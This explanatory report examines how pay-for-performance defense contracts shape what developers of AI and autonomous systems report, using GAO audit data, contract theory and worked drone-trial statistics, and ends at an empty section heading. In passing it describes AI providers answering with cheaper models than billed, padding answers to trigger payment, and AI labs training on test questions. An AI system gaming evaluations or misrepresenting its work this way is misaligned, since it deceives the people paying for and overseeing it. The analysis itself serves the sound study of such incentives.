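# How Payment for Demonstrated Performance Affects What Defense Contractors Report About AI and Autonomous Systems

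## How militaries pay for results and who does the testing

An outcome-contingent military contract makes some or all of the payment, or a later order, depend on a demonstrated result, such as a drone finding its targets in a trial or a boat completing a voyage without a crew. Much of the procurement literature uses the term "outcome-based" for the same idea. The practice dates back to at least 1909, when the US Army paid the Wright brothers $25,000 for an airplane and another $5,000 because it flew two full miles an hour faster than the contract's target.

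Militaries now also pay developers of artificial intelligence and autonomous systems (machines that choose some of their actions without a human operator) for results. The person who reports that a result was achieved often works for the company waiting to be paid. Most of these contracts and test reports are not public, so there is little direct evidence about AI systems. Much more information is available about how militaries handle payment and testing in general.

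### One drone, from contract to payment

Suppose the US Army wants a small drone that needs no pilot to find armored vehicles. It signs a $20 million agreement with a company for a prototype, and adds that it may buy 500 drones at $100,000 each if the prototype works. The drone and prices are imaginary, but the sequence is common.

The first $4 million is a milestone payment, which the buyer releases when it judges a defined event complete. Here the event is a design review, where company engineers present drawings and simulation results to the program office, the government team that manages the purchase and answers to its superiors for cost and schedule. The company supplies everything the officials see at the review. If the program office agrees that the review is complete, the company sends an invoice.

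The company receives another $6 million when it delivers two working aircraft and a flight-test report. It flies the drone 60 times on its own range and writes up the results. A government engineer may watch some of the flights, but the program office has only the company's report for the rest.

The remaining $10 million depends on a demonstration at an Army range, where the drone must find at least eight of ten vehicles. Eight is the pass mark, the score required for payment or orders. Army staff count the vehicles found this time, but the company still has some influence over the result. It chose the software version and told the Army which weather and terrain the drone could handle, and the Army planned the trial around those conditions. If the drone misses a vehicle and the range's radio link turns out to have dropped, the company can ask for a no-test ruling, which strikes that attempt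 from the score.

An Army official then reads a summary of everything so far and decides whether to place the $50 million order. If the official places it, the drones arrive in ten batches of 50. A government inspector checks a few drones from each batch, often by watching company staff run the company's own test equipment. The inspector's signature for each batch releases a $5 million payment.

So half of the prototype money depends on evidence that comes largely from the company. The production order, worth two and a half times the whole prototype agreement, depends on a mixture of company and government evidence that an outsider would struggle to separate.

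### What releases the money

Real contracts combine several forms of payment, and they differ a lot in what the company has to show.

Under cost reimbursement, the government pays the developer's allowable costs as they arise, usually with a fee on top, whether or not the drone works. The company submits invoices and timesheets to get paid, and government auditors check them. Under a fixed-price contract, the company gets an agreed sum when it delivers the goods and the buyer accepts them. A government representative signs the acceptance record that triggers payment, relying partly on the company's own inspection data.

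US procurement rules allow the government to pay a company some of the money before delivery through performance-based payments, which work much like milestone payments. The contract lists events or measurable criteria with a sum for each, and the company requests payment, with evidence, when it believes it has met one. A contracting officer decides whether the evidence is good enough, usually on the program office's advice. The government later deducts these payments from the price it owes. How much the evidence proves depends on the event, since a record of a six-hour flight shows more about an aircraft than a record that a design review meeting took place.

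Award fees pay contractors for good work that officials cannot measure with a formula. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, described the usual steps in *Defense Acquisitions* (2005). Typically every six months, officials send in their views of the contractor's performance, and program staff compile them for an evaluation board. The contractor may submit a self-assessment and brief the board in person. The board recommends a rating, and a fee-determining official, usually from outside the program, makes the decision. The contractor can appeal it.

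Incentive fees use a formula. For example, a contract might set a target cost of $100 million and a target fee of $8 million, and cut the fee by 20 cents for every dollar of overrun. If the work costs $110 million, the fee falls by $2 million to $6 million. The parties can write similar formulas for delivery dates or for measured performance, such as a missile's range. The contracting officer applies the formula to cost records, delivery records or test data, many of which the contractor produces.

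A production option gives the government the right, but not the obligation, to order more on terms both sides have already agreed. An official who has test reports from both the company and the government decides whether to use it. For a young company, that decision may matter more than any fee.

The imaginary Army deal above was a prototype "other transaction" agreement, a flexible contract outside normal US procurement rules that can lead to production without a new competition. US law allows this if the original award was competitive and the company has successfully completed the prototype project. A finding of success is therefore worth more than the last milestone payment, because it can spare the company another competition. The agreement itself largely determines what counts as success and who supplies the proof.

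Prizes are the purest form of payment for results. In 2004, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, offered $1 million for a driverless vehicle that could finish a desert course. None finished, so DARPA did not award the prize. The next year it offered $2 million, and a Stanford University team won. DARPA ran and timed the race itself, so the teams' own reports about their vehicles did not affect who got paid.

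### Who does the testing

In contractor testing, the developer runs the tests and reports the results. In the drone example, this covers the 60 flights and thousands of simulated ones that nobody outside the company may ever see. Developmental testing looks for faults and checks technical specifications while the design can still change. The developer and the program office usually share this work, which makes sense for finding faults because the people who can fix the drone are present when it crashes.

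In operational testing, typical military users operate the system in realistic conditions, such as fatigue, bad weather and a simulated enemy, to see whether it does its job. For major weapon programs, US law bars the contractor's employees from helping to conduct these tests, except in roles they would also have in combat. The Pentagon's Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) reports on the testing separately from the officials who buy the weapons. Many smaller purchases, including many prototypes, never become large enough for the rule on contractor employees to apply.

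Acceptance testing checks whether an item meets the contract before the buyer formally takes delivery and pays. The buyer may do the testing or have someone else do it. A drone that cannot distinguish a tank from a barn will still pass if it meets a contract that specifies only weight, battery life and radio range.

### Why autonomy is harder to test than a gun barrel

Engineers can specify a gun barrel with a few numbers, including the bore, the muzzle velocity and how many rounds it can fire before wear spoils its accuracy. Anyone with the right instruments can check them. The barrel will perform tomorrow much as it did today, and an engineer who has results at two temperatures can estimate fairly well how it will perform at temperatures between them.

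Tank recognition is harder to check. The drone's developer trained a neural network, a program that adjusts itself to fit examples, on a large collection of pictures. No line of code defines what a tank looks like, so a reviewer cannot compare the code with the requirement. The requirement is also vague. "Find armored vehicles" doesn't specify what the drone should do about burned-out hulks, decoys and tractors under tarpaulins, and sometimes the right action is to hold off.

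The number of possible situations is also a problem. Six kinds of terrain, four light levels, five sorts of weather, six vehicle types, five kinds of camouflage and three levels of radio jamming make 10,800 combinations, and a trial with ten vehicles samples at most ten of them. Results under similar conditions are less reassuring than they are for a barrel, because learned systems can fail abruptly after small changes that a person would hardly notice, and an enemy will look for those changes.

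Errors also compound when a system acts on its own. If a drone takes a wrong turn, that changes what its sensors detect next, and no pilot is there to correct it. Developers keep updating the software too, so soldiers may receive a different version from the one that passed testing.

Model behavior here means what an AI or autonomous system does across all such conditions, including its failures. A score of eight out of ten on one range is only a small sample of that behavior. The developer usually knows far more about it than the buyer, because the developer holds the training data, the simulations and the records of failed flights.

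### How contingent has the money been?

Much of the money that contracts made contingent on performance has been paid almost automatically. The most thorough evidence is American and two decades old. For *Defense Acquisitions*, GAO drew a random sample of 93 contracts from the 597 Pentagon award-fee and incentive-fee contracts that were active in fiscal years 1999 to 2003 and had at least one action worth $10 million or more. Contracts of these types accounted for 4.6 percent of the Pentagon's contract actions above $25,000 in those years but 20.6 percent of the dollars, over $157 billion. GAO staff asked the officials in charge of each sampled contract a standard set of questions, read the contract files, and compared the fees with the programs' progress.

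GAO estimated that the median award-fee contract had paid out 90 percent of the available fee, and that total fees paid came to about $8 billion. Contractors received no fee in just 1 percent of evaluation periods. When a contractor missed part of its fee, officials could move the unearned amount to a later period, a practice known as rollover. About half of the award-fee contracts used rollover, which gave contractors at least a second chance to earn an estimated $669 million.

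Four large development programs show how little the fee had to do with the state of the program:

| Program | Growth in development cost | Delay | Award fee to main contractor | Share of available fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comanche helicopter | 41.2% | 33 months | $202.5 million | 85% |
| F/A-22 fighter | 47.3% | 27 months | $848.7 million | 91% |
| Joint Strike Fighter | 30.1% | 11 months | $494.0 million | 100% |
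| Space-Based Infrared System High (satellites) | 99.5% | over 12 months | $160.4 million | 74% |

(The Joint Strike Fighter contractor had in fact missed some fee along the way. The program kept all of it available for later, so GAO counted none of it as lost.)

Part of the explanation is what officials chose to reward. On one Navy shipbuilding contract, half of the award fee, $28 million, depended on things like the contractor's responsiveness to officials, the accuracy of its proposals and the punctuality of its paperwork. The contractor could earn that money without making any test result look better than it was. GAO examined whether the fees improved programs, and its findings don't establish whether contractors reported honestly. They do suggest that a bad test result cost the contractor little under most award fees of the period.

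GAO found two exceptions, both at the Missile Defense Agency. The contractor for the Airborne Laser, an aircraft-mounted weapon for shooting down missiles, had earned 95 percent of the available award fee despite delays and rising costs. In June 2002 the agency rewrote the plan so that the fee depended on a successful demonstration by December 2004. The contractor missed the deadline and received none of the $73.6 million available. For Terminal High Altitude Area Defense, a ground-based system, the agency set aside a separate $50 million pool. The contractor would get $25 million if one of the first two test flights succeeded, and would owe the government a $15 million credit if the missile missed.

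The award-fee plan for one intercontinental ballistic missile program instead let the government take back fees it had already paid if performance problems came to light later. This seems better suited to systems whose faults surface slowly, though GAO gave no figures on the program's use of the clause.

Officials believed these fees had improved performance on an estimated 77 percent of the contracts, but the Pentagon had not collected data to confirm this and did not track how much it paid in such fees. Earlier studies that GAO reviewed had found that contractors often care more about winning future government work than about extra profit on the current job. If that is still true, the prospect of a production order puts more pressure on a drone developer than any award fee would.

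The problem persisted in 2025. *Outcome-Based Contracting* (Finkenstadt and Cummins, 2026) summarizes a September 2025 GAO report on the F-35, formerly called the Joint Strike Fighter. The program had paid hundreds of millions of dollars in incentive fees while engines and aircraft were consistently late, and a contractor could deliver up to 60 days late and still collect part of the fee for on-time delivery. By July 2024 the program had also begun provisionally accepting 174 aircraft that lacked combat-capable software.

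### The push for speed since November 2025

On November 7, 2025, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an overhaul of weapons buying at the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War. The department's *Secretary of War Announces Acquisition Reform* lists the documents, including a memorandum on the buying system and a longer strategy. In the memorandum, as quoted by DefenseScoop, Hegseth blamed slow deliveries partly on "broken incentives" that reward meeting every specification at the expense of delivering on time. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition*, published in December 2026, supports his complaint about the pace, putting the average time to get a new weapon system to troops at 12 years.

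In a memorandum, Hegseth gave officials 180 days to write contracting guidance that rewards early performance and penalizes delay, according to Inside Government Contracts' *From DAS to WAS* (2025). *Discussion on Hegseth memo* (Hastings, 2026), a briefing on a version of the memorandum with a slightly different title, gives more detail. The rewards and penalties would be proportional to how early or late the delivery is. Officials would keep a scorecard for each portfolio, a group of related programs under one executive. The primary measure would be the time from an agreed need to a usable capability, and the secondary measures would include whether the equipment is in working order on a given day. The pay of program managers and portfolio executives would depend partly on delivery time, along with competition and mission outcomes.

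Under the Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy*, companies would demonstrate their products through modeling or prototypes, and those that succeed would be "eligible for contract awards" to develop and produce them. The department also wants to use prototype agreements more widely, for production as well as development. For the scorecards, it wants staff to draw on existing sources, "including contractor data and automated reporting mechanisms."

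Under the same strategy, the department plans more self-certification by "mature vendors," less testing before certification and acceptance, and less central oversight of tests, with the military services taking charge for most programs. Portfolio executives are to supervise testing staff directly. Combined with the pay rule that Hastings describes, this would mean that an official whose income depends partly on delivery time also supervises people who might find a reason to delay. The strategy also promises more test ranges and more working testers, so the volume of testing could rise even as fewer outsiders review it.

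*Defense Acquisition System Reforms* (Swabb, Olsen and colleagues, 2025) points out that the False Claims Act, which penalizes companies for false claims on government money, and a criminal statute on major contract fraud still apply. Selective reporting, where a company reports true results but omits or obscures those that count against its system, is harder to punish under these laws. It is uncertain how far the services will carry the reforms. In its December 2026 review, GAO found that their plans followed some practices of leading companies but fell short on others, such as letting portfolio managers make trade-offs.

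### The case for paying by outcome, and the missing data

Under cost reimbursement, the taxpayer carries most of the risk of failure. Paying for results moves some of that risk to the company, which is better able to reduce it, and lets the company choose its methods. That freedom is valuable in software, where a detailed government specification can be out of date before it is signed.

Finkenstadt and Cummins's strongest numbers come from jet engines. Rolls-Royce sells engine support by the flying hour, so it earns less when an engine sits in the workshop. A 2012 study of 305 of its engines associated such contracts with a 25 to 40 percent gain in reliability over conventional ones. This result favors outcome-contingent payment, but flying hours are among the easiest outcomes to measure. Buyer and seller can both count them, but they can't measure a drone's skill at recognizing tanks as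 easily.

Finkenstadt and Cummins rely mostly on practitioners' opinions, gathered through 14 interviews in eight countries, two focus groups with 34 people, a survey of federal procurement staff and a roundtable of 62 executives. They acknowledge that data from actual contracts are still too sparse for long-term conclusions. Almost all their interviewees preferred hybrid contracts, in which the buyer covers basic costs in the usual way and shares any extra value with the supplier. They also warn that suppliers under performance contracts tend to work toward the measure and lose sight of the effect it was meant to represent.

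Attribution is a more basic obstacle, because an agency paying for an outcome has to know how much of it the contractor caused, as opposed to market conditions, outside events or the government's own decisions. *Outcome-Based Contracting in U.S. Government* (2026), a companion report by Finkenstadt and Cummins, lists data as one of five conditions for success. Agencies largely cannot meet that condition, according to a Washington Technology article on the report, *Outcome-based strategies must come before outcome-based contracts*. "Attribution is the mechanism of payment," Finkenstadt told the reporter. "We don't have the systems to pull that off." The government's main database on contractor performance has historically been open only to officials who are currently choosing a supplier, and it does not connect with the finance or contract-writing systems. Baselines are often missing too,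 which makes targets arbitrary.

In the imaginary drone example, a brigade destroys more enemy vehicles after receiving the drone, but it also received better artillery and fresher satellite pictures that month. Nobody can say how much of the improvement the drone company should be paid for. The obvious alternative is to pay for something officials can count, such as hitting eight out of ten vehicles on a range. Weak data on real outcomes probably pushes buyers toward staged demonstrations, although no study here measures how often that happens.

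The Pentagon is going ahead in at least one case where attribution will be difficult. In September 2026 its Chief Digital and AI Office announced a prototype agreement worth up to $100 million in the first year with Red Cell Partners, a firm that founds and funds technology companies. *Pentagon partners with venture studio to pilot shared services contract model* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Red Cell pays all the upfront costs and that its companies use AI to replace work the Pentagon now buys elsewhere. A Red Cell spokesperson said the companies "get paid if they can prove they saved the department money," and gave the hypothetical example of an AI auditor that lets the Air Force cancel expensive consulting contracts. The Air Force might have cancelled some of those contracts anyway, since the department has been cutting consultants for other reasons. Neither the spokesperson nor the official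 whom Vincent quoted explained who would calculate the savings or against what baseline.

Agencies can also use AI to measure results. Finkenstadt and Cummins discuss procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman's warning about agencies that defer to AI tools whose vendors keep their workings secret. If an agency uses a vendor's proprietary AI to judge whether a contract has achieved its outcome, it may be unable to reconstruct or challenge the decision that releases payment. Finkenstadt and Cummins advise agencies to include in the contract the right to see how such a tool applies the criteria and to overrule it.

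## Why a pass mark tied to money changes what is worth reporting

When a buyer pays for something countable, such as vehicles found on a range, the developer must decide how to use its engineers' time and what to tell the buyer about the results. Economists have models of both decisions, many of them older than military AI. In these models, the buyer is the principal, the developer is the agent, and each looks after its own interests. Real companies also care about their reputations and about the soldiers who use their products, so the models are a better guide to what a contract makes profitable than to what a particular company will do.

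### Effort follows the measured task

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) provides the standard model of effort, in which an agent has several tasks and limited attention, and the principal can measure only some of the tasks. Critics of paying teachers by their students' test scores had already made the argument informally, saying that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

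Suppose the Army can measure how well a drone finds vehicles on a range (task 1) but not how well it leaves decoys and tractors alone (task 2). In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the rate of pay for task 1 that serves the buyer best is

a = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²·(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are what a little more effort on each task is worth to the buyer. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are the rates at which each task gets harder as the developer does more of it, and C₁₂ is how much harder work on one task makes the other. The developer's dislike of risk is r, and σ² is the noise in the measurement.

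With perfect measurement the denominator is 1. This example also sets B₁, B₂ and C₂₂ to 1. If the tasks don't compete for attention (C₁₂ = 0), the best rate is 1, so the developer gets the full value of its extra work on task 1. If they compete (C₁₂ = 0.5), the best rate falls to 0.5. If the unmeasured task is also worth twice as much (B₂ = 2), the best rate falls to zero, even though the buyer measures task 1 perfectly.

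If work on one task instead makes the other easier (C₁₂ = −0.5), the best rate under the formula rises to 1.5. Strong incentives are therefore fine if the same engineering that finds tanks on a range also rejects tractors in a field.

Holmstrom and Milgrom used the model to explain why home remodeling contracts seldom reward finishing on time, although delays are common and such a clause would be easy to write. A homeowner who paid for speed alone would get fast, careless work. Commercial builders do sign such clauses, but their customers are better at specifying and checking quality. Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge another explanation, that homeowners keep changing the plans. The result in favor of flat pay depends on the assumption that the agent will do some decent work without a bonus, which seems reasonable for a contractor with professional pride.

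Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, applied this model to AI benchmarks, the standard question sets laboratories use to compare their models. Most benchmarks average all their questions equally, so a laboratory that wants a higher average should work on whichever questions are cheapest to improve on. Using published families of small language models, they estimated that fine-tuning on example answers was the cheapest way to improve on half of the questions, and that reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, was cheapest for about a third. Pretraining, the long initial training on general text, was cheapest for only 14 percent, and those questions cost a median of 29 times as much to improve on as the ones best suited to fine-tuning.

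A laboratory trying to raise its average score would therefore neglect weaknesses that only pretraining can fix. But the models were far smaller than today's leading ones, and Haupt and colleagues estimated costs without observing any laboratory's choices. For a benchmark with a single question, they would set its weight at wx/(x + rs). Here w is its value to society, x is how easily effort improves it, s is the noise in the result and r is again the dislike of risk. A military test designer could apply the same rule to trial conditions, but only if people could agree on the value of w for each one.

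### Why silence should count as bad news

A developer also knows things that the trial doesn't show. One line of economic theory holds that the developer will reveal them voluntarily. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller with a box that could hold from zero to 100 apples. The label on the box may be vague but not false. If it promises at least six apples, buyers conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. If there is no label, they assume that the box is empty. The seller can't gain from vagueness and might as well print the true number.

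Milgrom (1981) reached a similar result in *Good News and Bad News* for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but can't misreport them. The buyer assumes that whatever is missing is very unfavorable, so the salesman's best reply is to disclose everything. By this logic, if the drone company reports on its flights in sun, rain, snow and dust but leaves out fog, the Army should assume that the drone is useless in fog. The company would then gain by publishing any fog result better than that.

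The argument needs several conditions, and military AI contracts can easily break them:

- The buyer must be able to check claims cheaply afterward. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can verify, with a doctor's claim to be the best in the world. "Reliably identifies armored vehicles" is closer to the doctor's claim.
- The buyer must know that the seller has the information. A company that says nothing about fog may never have flown in fog.
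- The buyer must be able to detect withholding, and communication must cost nothing. Without these conditions, Milgrom's salesman reports the most favorable data and keeps the rest.
- The buyer must have thought of the problem. Li, Peitz and Zhao (2014), in *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness*, modeled a market in which some customers don't know that a product might have a certain defect. The more of these customers there are, the less likely the seller is to disclose it.

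The buyer must also be willing to act on its suspicion. A program office that is accountable for keeping to schedule may prefer not to ask how the system performs in fog, although none of these models includes such a buyer.

*Relying on the Metrics of Evaluated Agents* (Wang, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) models a buyer who doesn't know that a particular measurement exists until the agent mentions it. The agent must decide whether to mention it before the buyer sets the price. The agent gains by revealing measurements that identify the most costly jobs, because the buyer then pays more for those jobs, and by concealing measurements that identify the cheapest ones. A university, for example, might tell a government funder how many low-income students it enrolls but not mention the private donations it expects. Sometimes the agent does best by revealing a measurement with noise added, and the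 buyer can gain from this too.

Wang and colleagues tested the model on ride prices from Uber and Lyft. The model concerns prices and costs, so applying it to pass marks is a stretch, but the drone company seems to have a similar incentive. The company would want the Army to know that fog makes vehicles hard to find, since the Army might then lower the pass mark for foggy days. It has less reason to mention that vehicles on pale desert sand are unusually easy to find.

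A rule requiring disclosure of every result would not fully solve the problem. Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* describes a prosecutor who must report everything an investigation finds but can design the investigation. The judge starts out believing that 30 percent of defendants are guilty, and convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Suppose the prosecutor chooses an investigation that implicates all the guilty and three-sevenths of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, it implicates 30 guilty people and 30 innocent ones. The judge convicts all 60, despite knowing how the investigation worked and seeing everything it found. A drone company that helps choose the terrain and weather for its own trial has some of the same power. Compulsory disclosure can also discourage testing, because a company can't be made to disclose failures it never tested for.

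### Seventeen out of twenty

Suppose the Army gives the drone a longer trial, with 20 attempts to find a vehicle. The drone passes if it has at most three scored failures. If its true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of passing is the sum, for k from 0 to 3, of

C(20, k) · (1 − p)ᵏ · p²⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to pick which k attempts fail. A drone with a true success rate of 90 percent passes about 87 percent of the time, and one with a rate of 70 percent passes about 11 percent of the time. That is a fairly good test, given that it uses only 20 attempts.

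If the developer can get two failures struck by no-test rulings, and the Army doesn't rerun those attempts, the drone can fail five times and still pass. The developer could also run the whole 20-attempt trial three times on its own range and report only the best result.

| True success rate | Chance of passing, all attempts scored | With two failures struck | With the best of three trials reported |
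|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 87% | 99% | over 99% |
| 80% | 41% | 80% | 80% |
| 70% | 11% | 42% | 29% |

Striking failures and repeating trials both help mediocre drones most, because good ones were likely to pass anyway. Suppose half of all competing drones succeed 90 percent of the time and half succeed 70 percent of the time. If each drone gets a single trial with every failure counted, about 11 percent of those that pass are 70 percent drones. If every developer can get two failures struck, that share rises to about 30 percent. If a developer can instead choose from ten full trials, a 70 percent drone has about a 68 percent chance of passing at least one, and developers can run a simulated trial thousands of times.

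Rerunning the struck attempts reduces the advantage but doesn't remove it. The 70 percent drone would still pass about 31 percent of the time, because it gets two more chances to succeed.

No-test rulings can distort the score even when each of them is correct. If the range equipment breaks down at random in one attempt out of ten, and the developer points this out only when the drone has failed, the 70 percent drone's chance of passing rises from 11 to 17 percent, even though every struck attempt involved broken equipment. The remedy is to rule on the equipment before anyone looks at the result, or to strike successes on the same grounds as failures.

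### What the struck failures are worth

Suppose the developer receives $10 million if its drone passes and has already finished spending money on it. For the drone that succeeds 70 percent of the time, striking two failures from the record raises the chance of passing by 31 percentage points, which is worth about $3.1 million on average.

Improving the drone's true success rate from 70 to 80 percent would raise its chance of passing by 30 percentage points, which is worth about $3.0 million. So the payment gives the developer about as much reason to dispute two failures as to fix a third of all the drone's failures, and disputing them probably costs less.

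If the developer would have to deceive the Army to get the rulings, a penalty might stop it. A $20 million penalty outweighs the average gain of $3.1 million only if the chance of detection is above about 15 percent, or about 13 percent if the Army also takes back the $10 million. The threshold rises if passing brings in more money. For example, a production order with another $5 million in profit makes the two struck failures worth about $4.6 million, and the $20 million penalty alone then deters the developer only if the chance of detection is above about 23 percent. These figures assume a developer that cares only about average profit. A company that a $20 million penalty would bankrupt might be more cautious, or might take the gamble because it will go bankrupt without the contract.

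A pass mark also rewards real improvement unevenly. Raising a drone's success rate from 80 to 90 percent is worth about $4.6 million to the developer, but raising it from 50 to 60 percent is worth only about $150,000, because a drone that succeeds 60 percent of the time still almost never passes. Above 95 percent the developer has almost nothing left to gain, even though a drone that fails 1 percent of the time is much better for soldiers than one that fails 5 percent of the time.

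### How many clean trials prove a reliability

Some test plans allow no failures at all, which makes the statistics simple. A system with true reliability R gets through n independent trials without a failure with probability Rⁿ. If the buyer wants confidence C that the reliability is at least R, then a system that only just reaches R should get through no more than 1 − C of the time. Setting Rⁿ equal to 1 − C gives

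n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

For 90 percent reliability at 80 percent confidence, n is 15.3, so the buyer needs 16 trials. The number grows quickly as the requirements rise:

| Reliability to prove | Trials at 80% confidence | Trials at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 16 | 29 |
| 95% | 32 | 59 |
| 99% | 161 | 299 |

An honest developer whose product meets the requirement can easily fail the test. A drone with exactly 90 percent reliability has less than a 19 percent chance of passing all 16 trials, and it would need about 98.6 percent reliability to have an 80 percent chance. The developer therefore has a strong motive to get a failure struck. Striking a single failure raises the 90 percent drone's chance of passing to 51 percent and lowers the buyer's confidence from over 80 percent to below 50 percent.

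Passing the 20-attempt trial is weaker evidence of reliability than the pass mark suggests. A drone that passes with exactly three failures has succeeded 85 percent of the time, but at 80 percent confidence the buyer can conclude only that its true success rate is above about 74 percent. All these calculations also assume that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Sixteen successful flights over the same field on the same morning might be poor evidence of the drone's reliability anywhere else.

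### Tests for developers who know their own product

A developer that knows its product is poor can also decide not to enter the trial, and a well-designed test can encourage it to stay out. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) works out how to design such a test, using drug approval as its main example.

In their example, a company can pay $10 million for a clinical trial that 80 percent of effective drugs and 5 percent of ineffective ones pass, and passing leads to approval. The company knows whether its drug is effective. If approval brings $100 million, a company with an ineffective drug expects to receive only $5 million, so it doesn't run the trial. If approval brings $1 billion, it expects to receive $50 million from the same trial, so it runs it. With 20 times as many ineffective drugs as effective ones, 56 percent of approved drugs would then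 be ineffective.

The condition that keeps bad products out is

(chance that a bad product passes) × (reward for passing) ≤ (cost of entering)

In the billion-dollar case, lowering the false approval rate from 5 percent to 0.5 percent makes entering with a bad product unprofitable again, on average. Bates and colleagues extend this condition to contracts with graded payments. Under each payment rule, the payment divided by the cost of entering must be an e-value, a nonnegative score that averages no more than 1 when the product is bad. They prove that such contracts are the safest choice for a regulator who doesn't know how many bad products will be submitted.

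They also estimated how much a company would gain or lose by testing a known placebo under simplified versions of the US Food and Drug Administration's rules, assuming that final trials cost $50 million and approval brings $10 billion. The company loses $44 million on average if the agency requires success in two separate trials, but gains $444 million if success in either trial is enough. The second rule is looser than the agency's usual practice, though the agency has approved at least one drug, aducanumab, after one successful and one unsuccessful trial.

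With an 11 percent chance of earning a $10 million payment, the developer of the imaginary 70 percent drone can expect $1.1 million on average. If preparing for and entering the trial costs $2 million, the developer should not enter. If it expects two no-test rulings, its average payment rises to $4.2 million and it should enter. Lenient scoring therefore attracts more weak systems to the trial and lets more of them pass. A buyer that covers trial costs to encourage small firms also attracts weak systems, because it removes the expense that kept them away.

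Later papers model applicants more realistically. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) models how an approval threshold affects who applies and what they report, and tests the model against public data on drug approvals. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) covers applicants with different attitudes to risk, and *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) covers applicants who adapt their experiments as they go.

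The original model assumes that the applicant can't secretly affect the trial's outcome, so the regulator can calculate how often a bad product passes. If the developer can influence the scoring, the real rate is higher than the calculated one, and a contract that seems safe based on the calculation may not be safe.

### Paying AI providers by results

Contract theorists have recently begun studying commercial AI services, where the customer often can't see which model is doing the work, so a provider can charge for an expensive model and answer with a cheap one. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) proposes paying according to the quality of the answer, with a cheap check on every answer and an expensive second check on some.

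One paper used existing data on three OpenAI models to compute the best contract for a customer who can check answers in two ways. The cheap check was whether an answer ran to more than 250 characters, and the expensive one was a comparison with an answer from a stronger model. Under the best contract, the customer paid 3 cents for a long answer without running the comparison. The customer ran it on short answers and paid 47 cents for each one that won. This made it worthwhile for the provider to use the best of the three models, and the customer's net benefit was 14 percent higher than under the best contract with only one kind of check. The result depends on assumed values, including $2 for each good answer, and no provider was paid this way.

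A provider could game this contract by padding a poor answer past 250 characters to collect the 3 cents. Haupt and colleagues cite research showing that AI laboratories already distort published benchmark rankings, for example by disclosing scores selectively, training on test questions and tuning the format of prompts.

A second experiment by Saig and colleagues, on software repairs, is more useful to military buyers. The customer ran two tests on each model's work and could then pay for eight more. When the extra tests were cheap, the best policy was to run them after the model passed both initial tests. When they cost more, it was better to run them after two failures, and when they cost more still, to skip them. A no-test ruling usually starts with a second look at a failure, but when a second look is cheap, a buyer may learn more by re-examining successes.

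Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, argue for paying by outcome because charging by the amount of text rewards wordiness and flat subscriptions reward cutting corners. They acknowledge that evaluation is noisy, costly and often done by AI. *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (2026) reports a simulation in which switching from billing by text to sharing the value of verified work reduced wrong deliveries by about 95 percent and correct deliveries by about half. The simulation assumed that inspection gave an accurate probability that each piece of work was correct, which buyers of military AI usually lack. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (2026) shows that standard performance contracts can fail when there is an exit clause and nobody knows in advance how long the arrangement will last.

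Even a mathematically optimal contract can be fragile. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) gives an example in which moderate effort costs the agent 1 and produces a top result half the time, while high effort costs 2 and produces a top result five times out of six. All other results are middling. The best contract pays 3 for a top result and nothing for a middling one, much like a pass mark. The agent then earns an average of 0.5 after costs from either level of effort, so the contract relies on the model's assumption that the agent picks the higher one.

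If the agent can pass off one middling result in ten as a top one, its average earnings rise to 0.65 with moderate effort but only to 0.55 with high effort, because moderate effort produces more middling results to relabel. The agent therefore cuts back its effort, and a contract designed to get the best work no longer gets it.

### Four ways to reach the mark

A developer can reach 17 out of 20 by four different routes, and the score alone doesn't show which one it took.

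Real improvement raises the system's success rate in the conditions where soldiers will use it. The theory predicts that contractors will pursue it when the trial resembles those conditions, the system is close enough to the pass mark for progress to be profitable, and engineering costs less than the alternatives. A distant pass mark gives a contractor little incentive to improve a drone that succeeds 50 percent of the time, so a buyer who wants that drone to improve would do better to pay for smaller gains.

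Tuning a system to the test raises its score without improving its performance as much elsewhere. The drone company might train its software on pictures of the exact vehicles on the Army's range, and every number it reported would still be true. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts such tuning when the developer knows the trial conditions in advance and they cover only part of what the buyer cares about. Tuning becomes less attractive if the Army draws the conditions at random from a wide set and keeps them secret until the day of the trial.

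Selective reporting includes publishing the best of three trials, leaving out trials in fog, and asking to have a trial declared invalid (a "no-test") only after it fails. Milgrom's model predicts such reporting whenever the buyer can't tell that something is missing. A log of every flight, which the company can't edit, would make the omissions visible, as would an agreed list of trials if the company has to account for each one.

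Falsification means inventing results or secretly rigging real ones. The disclosure models can't predict it because they assume that nobody lies. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a 1989 case in which a South Carolina teacher gave students the answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating. The penalty calculation above does predict falsification when the gain from passing exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection. This is most likely when no outsider watches the contractor's testing.

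The False Claims Act is harder to use against omissions than against lies, so a developer that cares only about profit will leave out two failures rather than invent two successes if both would bring in the same money. The chance of getting caught depends partly on whether the person checking also wants the system to pass. Economists studied this problem with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India.

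## The Sergeant York air-defense gun, 1977 to 1985

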